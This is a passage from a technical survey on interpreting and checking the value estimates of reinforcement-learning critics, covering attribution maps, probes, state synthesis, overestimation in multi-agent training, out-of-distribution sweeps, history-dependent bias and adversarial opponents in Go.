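| Without the left-moving enemy direction | 0.36 | 4.69 | 0.97 | 0.07 |
| Original, with buzzsaws invisible in the game | 32.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Each edit mainly caused collisions with the intended hazard. Collisions with enemies moving right also increased after the second edit, perhaps because enemies can turn around. The buzzsaw edit caused only about 39% of the extra failures that invisible buzzsaws did (last row), so the network must have another way of detecting them.

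The experiment supports the labels better than the numbers on the maps. The researchers edited a layer that the actor and critic share, then measured how the agent played. This showed that the direction detects buzzsaws and that the agent needs it to avoid them. They didn't test whether a buzzsaw with an attribution of −5 points lowers the value by 5 points.

Even the sign of an attribution can mislead. Coins and long walls both appear at the end of every CoinRun level. If the value should rise by 2 points when the end comes into view, the network could add 1 point for the coin and 1 for the wall, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. The output would be right either way, but in the second case an accurate attribution would make walls look dangerous. A soccer critic could likewise give opposite signs to two defenders who always move together.

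The researchers could find interpretable directions only because the agent had trained on many different levels. When they trained a network on just 100 levels, two researchers judged between 4% and 53% of its directions interpretable, depending on the training run and the judge. With 100,000 levels, the range was 70% to 96%. The network trained on 100 levels seemed to have memorised how long each level took. The researchers suggest that varied training leads to interpretable features, but they consider this far from proven and admit that the ratings were subjective.

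### Testing claims from saliency maps

A *saliency map* shows which parts of an image affect an output. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, examined how researchers had used these maps to explain the behaviour of reinforcement learning agents. They found 46 claims in 11 papers. In 40 of these claims, the researchers used the map to propose what an agent had learned, but only 3 of the 46 came with more direct experimental evidence.

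Atrey and colleagues then tested three claims of this kind on agents that each play an Atari game alone. They used versions of the games in which an experimenter can change the game itself, for example by moving a wall, instead of painting over pixels, so the changed image is one that the game could produce. They made perturbation maps, gradient maps and maps that mask whole objects.

One claim concerned Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break bricks. Good agents often break a tunnel through the bricks and send the ball behind them. The tunnel is bright on the saliency map, which suggests the agent has learned to aim at tunnels. If so, a tunnel somewhere else should be bright too. When Atrey and colleagues shifted the bricks, the tunnel became less salient on the left and more salient on the right. Moving the ball and paddle to the left along with the bricks didn't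 restore the original pattern.

The other two claims concerned Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man. The score on the screen was often as salient as the player, so the agent might have been using it to guide its play. Atrey and colleagues changed the displayed score in four ways, such as freezing it or resetting it at intervals. The agent played worse by different amounts, but the saliency of the score hardly changed. The agent therefore depended on the score in some way, but the maps didn't show how much each change would hurt its play. Enemies also seemed more salient when they were close to the player, which suggested that the agent was tracking nearby threats. But over 1,000 frames, an enemy's distance had no consistent relationship to its saliency, and moving enemies closer made almost no difference to how salient they were.

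These results are evidence against the explanations more than against the maps. A network may really respond differently to tunnels on the left and right, perhaps because one of them was rare in training, and the map could be showing this correctly. The mistake would then be to describe the response as "aiming at tunnels". The experiments cover only two games and measure saliency mostly through action scores, so we can't infer from them how often claims about value maps would fail. But the same method can test such claims. For example, someone who thinks a soccer critic responds to an unmarked team-mate can move the team-mate elsewhere, still unmarked, and check whether the response follows.

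A check that takes less work is to compare the trained network with one that has random weights. Rupprecht, Ibrahim and Pal (2019), in *Finding and Visualizing Weaknesses of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, mention earlier findings that some saliency methods produce believable maps even for random networks. This can happen because blurring a player changes more pixels than blurring an empty patch of grass, so even a random network will often respond more to the player. To check a critic, an experimenter keeps the same architecture and image, replaces the trained weights with random ones and draws the map again. If the two maps look alike, the original map is weak evidence of what the critic learned. If they differ, training has affected the map, but the experimenter's explanation of it could still be wrong.

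### Training a probe

An attribution map can show that a region matters without showing what the network has computed about it. A *probe* tries to predict a specific concept from the network's activations. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, used probes on a network that learned chess entirely by self-play. The network plays both sides, so the evidence comes from a two-player game with only one learner. It has a shared body of 20 blocks and two outputs, a policy and a value. The value is the expected result of the game, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. AlphaZero still uses this value output after training to search for moves, unlike an ordinary actor-critic agent, which uses its critic only during training.

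Their method works as follows.

1. Define the concept as a calculation on the chess position, such as 1 if the player has both bishops and 0 otherwise.
2. Collect positions and calculate the concept for each. McGrath and colleagues used about 100,000 positions from human games for most concepts.
3. Run the frozen network on every position and store the activations of one layer.
4. Fit a simple formula that predicts the concept from those activations.
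5. Measure the accuracy of the predictions on new positions.

For a concept that can take any value, the formula is w · z + b, where z is the list of 16,384 activations. The fitting procedure chooses the weights w and the constant b to minimise

average of (w · z + b − c)² + λ(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |b|)

where c is the true value of the concept. The second part is a penalty that pushes most of the weights to zero. It is there to keep the probe simple, because a complicated probe could learn to work out the concept on its own from the positions of the pieces.

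The accuracy measure r² is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a probe that always guesses the average. McGrath and colleagues calculated it for every block of networks saved at many points in training. They could then plot which concepts became predictable, at what point in training and in which block.

One control was a probe trained directly on the network's input, which already contains the whole position. The network can't add information to the input and can only make some of it easier to extract. If a probe works just as well on the input as on the tenth block, the first ten blocks haven't made that information easier to extract. The number of pieces of each type, for example, was easy to predict from the input and from every block. A second control was a probe trained to predict random numbers, which should fail on new positions. Comparing networks from different stages of training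 is a further safeguard, since the probing method stays the same and only the network changes.

### What AlphaZero's network represents

Probes became able to predict many human concepts during training. One was the total score that Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program, gives to a position. The probes could hardly predict this score early in training, but after 64,000 of the million training steps their r² was above 0.75 from the tenth block on. Predictions of many other concepts began to improve at around 32,000 steps, and a second training run gave similar results.

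The probes could predict whether the opponent was threatening checkmate, and they were more accurate at deeper layers. McGrath and colleagues infer that the network computes the opponent's possible moves and their consequences, at least one move ahead, before any search. A soccer critic might similarly compute whether an opponent can intercept a pass, and probing each layer for interceptions could test this.

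Other concepts, such as one of Stockfish's measures of threats, were easiest to predict in an early block and harder in later ones. The network may use them for an intermediate calculation and then discard them, or later store them in a form that a linear probe can't read. An interpreter who looked only at the last layer would miss them.

McGrath and colleagues also looked at the positions where the probe's prediction of the Stockfish score was furthest from the real one. In 12 of these, the prediction favoured White more than the real score did, and in all 12 White could take Black's queen. Many of these positions were in the middle of a queen exchange. Stockfish's scoring formula doesn't have to account for an unfinished exchange, because Stockfish's search continues until the exchange is over. AlphaZero's network may have to look ahead by itself.

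A successful probe doesn't show that the network uses the concept. Suppose one unit in a soccer critic copies the goalkeeper's position, but every later layer gives that unit a weight of zero. A probe could predict the goalkeeper's position perfectly, even though the unit has no effect on the value. The probe might also be detecting something that usually occurs with the concept, and testing on new game states doesn't rule this out if the two still occur together.

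The natural remedy is to change the relevant activations and see how the output changes, as the CoinRun researchers did. McGrath and colleagues discuss this but warn that the changed activations may be unlike any the network normally produces. Changing the chess position instead is also difficult. For instance, moving a queen that is pinned in front of its king to safety exposes the king to check, which changes two concepts instead of one.

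A failed probe is equally hard to interpret. If the network represents a threatened queen by activity at the queen's square, a probe with few non-zero weights may learn only the squares where queens are most often in danger. Its r² then stays below 1 even though the network contains all the information.

### Explaining the value with concepts

The probes predict concepts from activations. To connect the concepts to the value output, McGrath and colleagues turned the problem round and predicted the value from the concepts:

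v̂ = tanh(w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + b)

Here v̂ is the predicted value, and the function tanh keeps it between −1 and 1. In the first version, each c is the difference between the two players' numbers of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks or queens. Chess books usually count a pawn as 1, a knight or bishop as 3, a rook as 5 and a queen as 9. From about 128,000 training steps onward, the fitted weights were close to these values, although nobody had given them to the network.

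In the second version, the concepts were six of Stockfish's broader measures, rescaled to make their weights comparable. Material, which mainly reflects the pieces each side has, began to predict the value at about 16,000 steps. King safety, threats and mobility became important at 32,000 steps, while control of space came later and had a low weight.

Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and co-author of the study, looked at games between versions of AlphaZero from different stages of training before he saw the other results. He thought that the version from 32,000 steps beat the one from 16,000 because it understood material better, and that the main advantage at 64,000 was a better understanding of king safety. His account, based on how the versions played, broadly matches the order in the regression.

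The regression still describes only the value output, so it doesn't show that the network multiplies a count of queens by a weight. If two concepts usually rise together, the regression may attribute one's effect to the other. The weights are also averages over all the sampled positions, and an extra queen may be worth very little when the other side is about to give checkmate.

All of these concepts came from people, so the study couldn't find ideas that people don't have. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) describes a search for new ones. The researchers used AlphaZero's training history to pick out complex positions and looked for directions in the activations without naming concepts in advance. They kept a concept only if they could teach it to another AI agent and it seemed absent from human games. Four of the world's top grandmasters then studied puzzles based on the concepts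 to see whether they could understand and use them. Teaching a concept to another agent is a stricter test than predicting it with a probe, because the concept has to be useful for choosing moves. The method still assumes each concept corresponds to a single direction with few non-zero weights.

### Looking for value without labels

In *Finding the estimate of the value of a state in RL agents*, Dumas, Laurito and colleagues tried to find value inside a network using a probe trained without value labels. They trained PPO agents on two-player Pong, so this is one of the few such studies with more than one agent. They mostly studied an agent whose actor and critic were separate networks.

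Their method, *Contrast Consistent Search*, comes from work on language models. It needs pairs of inputs whose correct answers are related in a known way. In a zero-sum game, the two players' views of the same moment form such a pair, because the players' values are opposite. If the probe gives 0.7 for one player, it should give −0.7 for the other. Training penalises the probe when the two outputs don't cancel. A probe that always outputs 0 would meet this condition, so a second term penalises outputs near zero.

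This worked to some extent in the late layers of the critic. In the early layers of the critic and in the actor, the probe often found which side the ball was on or which player it was moving towards. A probe that outputs 1 when the ball is on the player's own side and −1 when it is on the other side satisfies both conditions at least as well as the true value does, because the two players' outputs always cancel and are never near zero. The method cannot distinguish value from any other quantity that changes sign when the players switch places, so it tends to find whichever one stands out most in the activations.

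Pong also made the task harder, because the critic's output was nearly constant until the ball had passed a player, while the ball moved all the time. Dumas and colleagues tried to remove the obvious features by normalising the activations, but they didn't test this step thoroughly. They also didn't measure how closely the probes matched the critic's output or the actual returns, and they describe the work as an initial exploration. One reader suggested moving the paddle so that it misses the ball by increasing distances, which should affect a probe for value but not a probe for which side the ball is on.

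The same method would probably be weaker for team-mates with a shared reward, because their values should be equal rather than opposite. A probe would also give equal outputs for both players if it had picked up the time remaining, the score, or anything else that their observations have in common.

### Generating states

*State synthesis* creates game states with a chosen property, such as a very low value, whereas probes and attribution maps need existing states. Rupprecht and colleagues used state synthesis on Atari games and a simulated car, with a single learner in each case.

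Adjusting the pixels of an image to raise the value usually produces a meaningless pattern that happens to get a high output. Rupprecht and colleagues therefore trained a *generator*, a network that turns a list of 100 numbers into a game image, on 10,000 frames of the agent's own play. They trained it to reproduce the frames, with extra weight on the parts that affected the agent most, and to make the agent respond to each copy as it did to the original. They then adjusted the 100 numbers until the generated image had the property they wanted.

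For an agent with one Q-value per action, the search was tried with several targets. Suppose three actions have values of 9, 8 and 7. To find good situations, the search raises the lowest value, 7, so that every action is good. To find bad ones, it lowers the highest value, 9. To find critical decisions, it increases the gap between the highest and lowest values, here 2. In a state with values of 9, 1 and −5, the gap is 14, so the choice of action matters much more.

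The method exposed a weakness in an agent that played Seaquest, in which a submarine has to surface for air. When the researchers generated states that gave a high value to going up, the submarine was often low on oxygen, as expected. But they also got low-oxygen states for all the other actions, which suggested that the agent hadn't learned to surface when it needed air. They then watched the agent play and found that suffocation was its main cause of death.

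In the driving simulator, the car trained among pedestrians who crossed only when it was safe. Rupprecht and colleagues generated states with a low predicted return. The images showed other cars and traffic lights, but none showed the car about to hit a person. They suspected that the agent hadn't learned to treat pedestrians as a danger. When they tested it among pedestrians who walked into the road while looking at their phones, the car ran them over.

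Both predictions were right, but the convincing evidence came from the test drive. The missing collisions were weak evidence by themselves because the generator learned from the same kind of driving as the agent and may have been unable to draw a collision. The generator's images can also lose details that the agent needs. In Pong, the agent scored 14 points with both the real frames and the generator's copies, but in Q*bert its score fell from 64 with the real frames to 31 with the copies. Synthetic Q*bert states are therefore a less reliable guide to what the agent would do in the real game.

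### How much work exists on multi-agent critics?

Very little work has looked inside the critics of agents that learn together. Apart from the Pong experiment, no well-known study from 2025 or 2026 applies probes, activation patching or sparse autoencoders to a multi-agent critic, though a less visible one may exist. Poupart and colleagues suggest searching the weights of QMIX's mixing network for groups of agents with similar roles, and using linear probes to track what each agent learns during training, but they don't test either idea.

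*Activation patching* tests whether activations affect a network's output by copying them from one run into another. In the corridor game, with agent 1 on cell 5, the value is 0.81 if agent 2 is on cell 3 and 1 if agent 2 is on cell 1. An experimenter could run a centralised critic on both states, then repeat the first run with some activations copied from the second. If the output rises from 0.81 to 1, those activations carry the effect of agent 2's position on the value. If it stays at 0.81, the critic either doesn't use them here or has the same information elsewhere, as the CoinRun network did with buzzsaws.

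Recent studies apply these tools to other kinds of network. *Not Just RLHF* (2026) has no critic and instead uses probes and patching on a language model under pressure from supposed peers. The researchers trained probes on ordinary questions with four possible answers, then applied them unchanged to the model under pressure. In the condition where the model gave in most often, the last layer's probe was right 0.5% of the time, far below the 25% expected from guessing. The activations pointed consistently to a different answer rather than just losing the original one.

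A *sparse autoencoder* converts a network's activations into a list of features, most of which are zero at any moment, and then reconstructs the activations from that list. Researchers hope that each feature will correspond to something recognisable. *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applies one to a game-playing agent's policy, not a critic, and also trains the features to predict the agent's action scores. An equivalent for a critic would have to predict the value output instead, and its features might be quite different.

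Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained a language model to play Diplomacy, a seven-player board game in which players negotiate in ordinary language. The training method has no critic. It plays groups of 16 games under the same conditions and judges each game by how far its return is above or below the group's average. The paper is still easy to confuse with research on critics because it combines sparse autoencoders with multi-agent reinforcement learning.

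Yan and colleagues fed transcripts of the trained model's games into a different language model, one that already had autoencoders available, and used those autoencoders to look for features that became more or less common as training went on. These features describe the text of the games, not the trained model's activations. One group, for example, reflected the trained model's habit of adopting the persona of Napoleon.

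Their tests are still relevant to reading features from a critic. They checked whether a feature's description helped other language models tell early transcripts from late ones. It did for 9 of 20 individual features and 26 of 29 groups of related features. But in studies with people, some features that seemed interesting and helpful were worse than useless when participants tried to apply them.

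## When is the critic's number wrong?

Sweeps, attribution maps and probes all describe a critic's output, whether or not that output is close to the true return. The output can be wrong because the critic learned its training games poorly, because the state is unlike any in those games, or because the critic's input leaves out the agents' memory. Even a critic that is accurate for the players in training can be wrong when one of them is replaced by a new partner or opponent.

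### Critics that help training despite large errors

*A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) tested the accuracy of the critics of agents trained with PPO and a related algorithm, TRPO. Each agent learned alone to control a simulated body, for example to walk on two legs. On states held out from training, the critics' outputs were close to their training targets but differed from the actual returns by about 50%. On the states used for training, they were close to both.

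A critic can fit its targets without fitting the returns because bootstrapping makes the targets depend on its own earlier outputs.

The agents still benefited from these critics, as agents trained without one earned just over a tenth as much reward. A small example shows how an inaccurate prediction can help. Suppose a policy with one adjustable weight picks either of two actions with equal probability, and the first returns 110 and the second 90. To get the change in the weight, the algorithm subtracts the critic's output, called the *baseline*, from the return, then multiplies the result by 0.5 after the first action or by −0.5 after the second.

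| Baseline | Change after action 1 | Change after action 2 | Average change | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no critic) | 55 | −45 | 5 | 50 |
| 50 (critic 50% too low) | 30 | −20 | 5 | 25 |
| 100 (exact value) | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

The inaccurate critic halves the noise, and it doesn't push the policy in the wrong direction, because the average change is the same in every row. If the algorithm also bootstraps from the critic, however, the critic's errors do bias the policy. Ilyas and colleagues saw a similar pattern in practice. The trained critics reduced the noise somewhat, but a value function they fitted to five million samples from the current policy reduced it much more. Good play is therefore weak evidence that a critic is accurate.

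The 50% figure also doesn't show how the error varies between states. A critic that outputs half the true return everywhere would produce a value map with the right shape but the wrong scale. If it instead outputs half the true return on one side of the pitch and one and a half times the true return on the other, the map's peak could easily be in the wrong place.

### Later measurements

*Improving Value Estimation Critically Enhances Vanilla Policy Gradient* (2025) argues that better value estimation is a key reason why PPO outperforms simpler algorithms. PPO normally splits its data into small batches, which gives the critic many learning steps. When the researchers used the whole batch at once in a task where a one-legged body learns to hop, the critic's errors were large and the policy was poor. But PPO updates the actor and critic in the same loop, so the actor also took fewer steps,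 and the comparison doesn't isolate the critic's effect.

*VinePPO* (2024) examined PPO's critic during the training of language models on reasoning problems. It compared the critic with an alternative that estimates each value by averaging the results of several simulated continuations. The critic's accuracy rose slowly to 65%, while the alternative's stayed between 70% and 90%. For most of training, the critic was also close to chance at identifying the best next step. It did worse at later steps of a solution, perhaps because early steps resemble the training data and a network can partly memorise them. These percentages may not carry over to soccer, but a critic with the same weakness would produce a map that ranks the options almost at random.

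A cheap way to detect a very poor fit is *explained variance*, usually calculated as

explained variance = 1 − Var(return − V̂) / Var(return)

where V̂ is the critic's output. A perfect critic scores 1 and a constant output scores 0. *T1* (2026), which trained a language model to carry out long tasks in a computer terminal, used this measure to set the critic's learning rate. With a rate 10 times the actor's, explained variance was −39, meaning that the critic's errors varied 40 times as much as the returns did. With a rate 20 times the actor's, it was 0.11.

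Explained variance doesn't detect a constant error, so a critic that is 1,000 points too high everywhere can still score 1. It can also be misleading if the "returns" in the formula include the critic's own predictions. *T1* avoids the second problem by using settings under which each return is the sum of the later rewards.

*A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping* (2026) points out that the critic's target drifts as the policies change, which causes some of the critic's error. An interpreter can remove this error by freezing every policy after training and continuing to train the critic on new games. The critic then estimates a fixed quantity, but it is no longer the critic that guided the agents' learning, so anyone studying how the agents learned still needs the original.

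### Overestimation in teams

Q-learning also tends to overestimate values. Its target includes the highest estimated Q-value in the next state, and when the estimates are noisy, the highest one is likely to be above its true value.

This overestimation gets worse with more agents because there are more joint actions to choose from. *Regularized Softmax Deep Multi-Agent Q-Learning* (Pan, Rashid and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with estimates drawn at random between 0 and 1, which average 0.5. If n agents have K actions each, the highest estimate averages Kⁿ/(Kⁿ + 1). With three actions, that is 0.75 for one agent, 0.9 for two and more than 0.998 for six. *QSIM* (2026) instead assumes normally distributed errors and derives an upper limit on the bias. This limit grows with the square root of the number of agents.

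VDN and QMIX also overestimate, even though they don't estimate each joint action separately. Suppose six agents each choose among three equally good actions, and the error in each utility is equally likely to be anywhere from −0.5 to 0.5. The utility of each agent's chosen action is then 0.25 too high on average, and VDN's total is 1.5 too high. QMIX's mixing network can amplify these errors further. *Dual Ensembled Multiagent Q-Learning with Hypernet Regularizer* (2025) shows that the utilities and the mixing network both contribute to overestimation. The bias also accumulates, because each overestimate becomes part of later targets.

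Pan and colleagues trained QMIX on a task in which three slow predators have to surround a faster prey. Its value estimates grew without limit during training, and the team's performance collapsed. The researchers first tried two fixes:

- *Clipped double Q-learning*, which works well for single agents, trains two estimates and uses the lower one. It slowed the growth of the utilities, but the mixing network amplified them more and more.
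- A penalty on the mixing network's slopes kept the slopes small early in training, but the utilities grew instead.

Combining the two also failed. The researchers then penalised Q_tot for moving away from the returns that the team actually received, which stopped the runaway growth. They also replaced the maximum in the target with a weighted average that favours high values. At each point in training, they took 100 recorded states and compared the average estimate with the average return from playing on from those states. With both changes, the two averages agreed closely. This is a good test for overestimation in general, but errors in opposite directions could cancel out across the 100 states.

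Other comparisons with actual returns also found overestimation. *QVMix and QVMix-Max* (2020) found it for QMIX in StarCraft battles. *Reducing Overestimation Bias in Multi-Agent Domains Using Double Centralized Critics* (2019) found it for MADDPG, whose actors learn to choose actions that their critics rate highly. Overestimation occurred in only some of the MADDPG training runs, but those runs ended with much worse performance. Standard PPO critics are less prone to this bias because their targets don't include a maximum over actions.

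It is easy to check whether the critic's output exceeds the largest return the rewards allow. Without MARLadona's guidance rewards, for example, no return can exceed 100, so an output of 150 would have to be wrong. This check would miss an output of 60 where the true return is 35, and finding that kind of error requires simulated games.

### States that play never produces

Training corrects a critic only on the states that occur in its games, and a sweep can easily include states that don't. In soccer, for example, team-mates spread out and defenders stay near the ball, so a sweep that moves one player and holds the others fixed soon produces a formation the teams would never adopt.

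Suppose again that every corridor game starts with agent 1 on cell 1 and agent 2 on cell 5, so only five of the 25 position combinations occur. The critic might output 0.2 when both agents are on cell 1, although the correct value is 0.656. No training game contains this state, so training doesn't correct the error. The error appears in any sweep that includes the state, and it lowers the partial dependence for agent 1 on cell 1 from 0.656 to 0.565.

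*Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) criticizes partial dependence plots, individual curves and permutation tests for relying on predictions for unrealistic combinations of inputs. A permutation test shuffles one input's values across the recorded cases and measures how much worse the predictions get. If a model uses both sex and pregnancy status, shuffling either one can require predictions for pregnant men.

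Hooker and Mentch tested the methods on simulated data with ten inputs, where they knew how much each input mattered. Two inputs had a correlation of 0.9 and the same weight as three others. With neural networks and random forests (models that average many decision trees), the two correlated inputs ranked above the three equally important ones, and often above an input with a 20% larger weight. When all the inputs were independent, the rankings were correct. The individual curves for neural networks also differed considerably from the true relationship when the inputs were correlated.

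Linear models gave the right ranking with or without the correlation. The problem therefore arises only when the inputs are correlated and a flexible model has to predict outside its data. A soccer critic meets both conditions. In a simpler simulation, only one of two correlated inputs affected the outcome. A random forest learned this where it had data, but its predictions elsewhere depended on both inputs.

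Hooker and Mentch recommend removing an input and retraining the model, shuffling an input only among similar cases, or fitting a simpler model to imitate the original. Retraining a critic without a player's position shows whether a critic needs that input, but not how the existing critic uses it. Shuffling among similar cases is better for studying an existing critic. The experimenter replaces a player's position only with positions from recorded moments when the ball and the other players were in similar places.

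### Accumulated local effects

Apley and Zhu proposed *accumulated local effects* (ALE) as an alternative to partial dependence. ALE measures the effects of small changes in an input and adds them up.

1. Divide the range of the variable into short steps.
2. For each step, find the recorded states in which the variable is already close to that step.
3. In each of those states, move the variable from the start of the step to its end, and record how much the output changes.
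4. Average the changes for each step, then add the averages from left to right.

In the corridor, the estimate for agent 1's step from cell 1 to cell 2 uses the two recorded states in which agent 1 is on either cell. When agent 2 is on cell 5, the move adds nothing to the value, because agent 2 still has four steps to go. When agent 2 is on cell 4, the move adds 0.073, so the average is 0.036. The table compares the methods for an exact critic and gives each result as the rise in value since cell 1.

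| Method | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 | Cell 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of recorded values | 0 | 0.073 | 0.154 | 0.244 | 0.344 |
| Partial dependence | 0 | 0.058 | 0.107 | 0.143 | 0.163 |
| Accumulated local effects | 0 | 0.036 | 0.077 | 0.122 | 0.172 |

Averaging the recorded values credits agent 1 with agent 2's progress. ALE attributes exactly half of the rise to agent 1, and the same calculation for agent 2 gives the other half. ALE uses only 13 of the 25 combinations, each of which is a recorded state or one cell away from a recorded state. It never uses the state with both agents on cell 1, so the error there doesn't affect the curve.

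ALE is only a partial remedy because its curve doesn't describe any particular game. The curve rises by 0.172 from cell 1 to cell 5, but moving agent 1 that far doesn't raise the value by 0.172 for any position of agent 2. The actual rise ranges from 0 to 0.344. Each step of the curve averages over different positions of agent 2, so the sum of the steps isn't the effect of one long move. ALE therefore can't replace a value map, which is supposed to describe one moment. Even ALE's short moves can produce unfamiliar states if the agents' recorded positions are very strongly correlated.

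### Masking the unsupported part of a map

For a map of one moment, the better solution is to hide the locations where the critic has too little relevant experience. An 80-by-80 map like those of Li and colleagues contains 6,400 states, all derived from one recorded state. At most a few of them are likely to have occurred in a game. An experimenter can use the following method to estimate whether the critic trained on anything similar to each of the others.

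1. Collect reference states from the last part of training, or from new games between the same policies. Early training games are less suitable, because the critic's values for them may be badly out of date.
2. Describe each state by the positions and velocities that the critic receives. Divide each number by its standard deviation so that metres and metres per second are comparable.
3. For each of the 6,400 states, calculate the distance to the tenth-nearest reference state. Using the tenth instead of the nearest prevents one freak moment from counting as support.
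4. Calculate the same distance for recorded states from separate games. Use the distance that 95% of them stay below as the limit.
5. Cover every location beyond the limit in grey. State the limit and the percentage of the map that is covered in the caption.

If 2,400 of the 6,400 states are within the limit, the map shows values for 37.5% of the pitch. If the brightest point of the original map is in the grey area, that map is not good evidence about where the player should stand.

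With many inputs, this test can be too lenient. For example, if a recorded state with 20 inputs differs from a reference state by 0.5 standard deviations in each, the distance between them is √(20 × 0.25) = 2.24. Moving a player a further 1.5 standard deviations away along one axis raises the distance only to 2.96, because the other 19 inputs haven't changed. The player could be in a very strange place and still pass. To catch more of these cases, each location should also have to pass a second test on only the inputs most relevant to the move, such as the player's position relative to the ball and the nearest team-mate.

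Another option is to train several critics on the same games from different random starting weights and cover the locations where they disagree. This takes much more computation. It can also miss errors, since networks with the same design may extrapolate in the same wrong way.

A mask doesn't measure accuracy. The critics that Ilyas and colleagues tested had large errors even on held-out states from their own agents' play, and a critic can also be right about a state that wasn't in its training data. An experimenter with a simulator can check by starting games from a masked location, but the players' policies never trained on such states either and may behave strangely in them.

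### When the critic sees more than the agents

A critic can also be wrong about ordinary states if it isn't given the information it needs. The full state includes everything about the game at that moment, but not the agents' *history*, which is what they have seen and done so far. If the agents have memory, their history affects how they will play, so the estimate of a critic that receives only the state can be wrong.

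For example, suppose a prize that gives a reward of 10 is behind one of two doors. Before opening a door, the agent can ask for a hint, which is always right but reduces its total reward by 1. Under its current policy, the agent asks for the hint and follows it in half of the games, and guesses in the other half. Rewards are not discounted. A state-only critic receives the location of the prize and the step number, but not whether the agent has had the hint.

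| Moment | Correct value given the agent's history | State-only critic |
|---|---|---|
| Before deciding whether to ask | 7 | 7 |
| After asking | 10 | 7.5 |
| After deciding not to ask | 5 | 7.5 |

The critic outputs 7.5 in both of the last two rows because they have the same state, and 7.5 is the average of 10 and 5. This is the correct average over the agent's possible histories, but the wrong value for each of them.

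This also reverses the training signal. The correct advantage is −1 + 10 − 7 = 2 for asking and 5 − 7 = −2 for not asking. With the state-only critic, the advantage is −1 + 7.5 − 7 = −0.5 for asking and 7.5 − 7 = 0.5 for not asking. The agent would learn not to ask for the hint, although the hint adds 5 to the expected return and asking subtracts only 1.

Lyu, Baisero and colleagues prove in *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that this can happen even if the critic has learned its state values perfectly. Their main example is Dec-Tiger, a standard test problem with two agents and two doors, one of which hides a tiger. Listening gives the team a reward of −2, and each agent then hears the tiger on the correct side with 85% probability. If both agents open the safe door, the reward is 20. The penalties for other choices are large, including −100 if the agents open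 different doors.

The agents in the example listen twice, then each opens the door that seems safer. The correct value at the start is −16.175, the sum of −4 for the two rounds of listening and an average of −12.175 for opening the doors. That average is low mainly because the agents sometimes choose different doors. The state-only critic gives −18.175, which is too low by 2, the penalty for one extra round of listening. The state doesn't include how often the agents have already listened, so the critic's value is based on each round having the same chance of leading to another. The expected number of rounds is then three instead of two.

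The error is much larger once the agents have information. If both have heard the tiger on the left twice, the probability that it is there is about 99.9%. Lyu and colleagues calculate a value of 19.93 for listening once more and then opening the right-hand door. This seems to leave out the 2-point penalty for the extra round of listening, which would reduce the value to 17.93. Both values are strongly positive, but the state-only critic still gives −18.175.

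Amato notes that MADDPG and COMA made state-only critics popular. The remedy is to give the critic the agents' histories as well as the state. Lyu and colleagues prove that such a critic's values, averaged over the possible states, equal the correct values for the histories. MAPPO's critic and QMIX use both kinds of input.

In practice, the bias often has little effect. Lyu and colleagues found no large differences between types of critic in most popular test environments, which they attribute to how little those environments hide from the agents. The bias doesn't arise if agents act only on their current observation and that observation depends only on the current state. Before using a state-only critic's map, an interpreter should check whether the agents have memory and whether they need it.

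Adding histories makes sweeps harder, because an experimenter who moves an opponent also has to change what the other players remember seeing.

Even with an exact critic, a team may not learn to play the joint action with the highest value, as in the 3-by-3 game. Lyu and colleagues confirmed this in experiments on a similar game. The best payoff was 11, but teams with centralised critics and teams with independent critics both settled on a payoff of 5.

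### New partners and opponents

A critic can be accurate for the players it trained with but wrong for others. When both agents are on cell 3 of the corridor, the value with the usual partner is 0.81. If the partner instead moves with probability one half at each step, the true value falls to 0.67. The critic still outputs 0.81 because it receives the partner's position but not its policy.

The differences in value between positions on the map change too. Moving agent 1 back to cell 2 lowers the value by 0.081 with the usual partner, but it lowers the true value by only 0.020 with the slow partner, because agent 1 usually has to wait anyway. A map from the original critic would therefore make agent 1's position look about four times as important as it is with the slow partner.

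The best-known example of such a failure is KataGo, a superhuman Go program that learned mainly through self-play and uses its value estimates to choose moves. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an opponent to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. The opponent won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, though it was not a strong Go player in general. In games KataGo lost, its estimated chance of winning could stay very high until shortly before its position collapsed.

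KataGo's estimates may still have been reasonable predictions of self-play. If a second copy of KataGo had taken over the opponent's side, it might not have found the winning moves, and the first copy might have won as often as predicted. Replaying the games from those positions with KataGo on both sides would test this. If the first copy usually won, the estimates were right about self-play and wrong only about the new opponent. If it usually lost, they were wrong about self-play too.

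*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences. The first added hand-made positions, based on the original attack, to KataGo's training. The second trained KataGo against a series of new attackers, and the third used a different network design. Some defences stopped the original attack, but newly trained opponents could still beat every defended version. Training against known opponents therefore doesn't guarantee that a learned value will stay accurate against an opponent trained to exploit its errors.

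A critic given the players' behavior might adapt better than one given only their positions. *MA-VLCM* (Shaik, Parameshwaran and colleagues, 2026) proposes such a critic, based on a pretrained vision-language model, which processes images and text. It predicts the team's return from a description of the task, a 32-frame video clip, and the agents' states and actions. The researchers trained it on examples of the same task performed by teams ranging from nearly random to nearly optimal.

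The critic was tested in a simulated warehouse and in off-road driving, including situations with different numbers of agents or new task constraints. The best version's predicted returns had a rank correlation with actual returns of 0.95 in familiar warehouse tasks and 0.86 in unfamiliar ones. In off-road driving, the correlations were 0.96 and 0.93. The off-road predictions also differed from the actual returns by a roughly constant amount, so the critic was better at ranking teams than at estimating their returns.

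These tests don't show how the critic handles an unfamiliar partner or an opponent that exploits its mistakes, because the teams were fully cooperative and the unfamiliar situations changed only the team's makeup or the task. Shaik and colleagues also haven't yet used the critic to train a policy.

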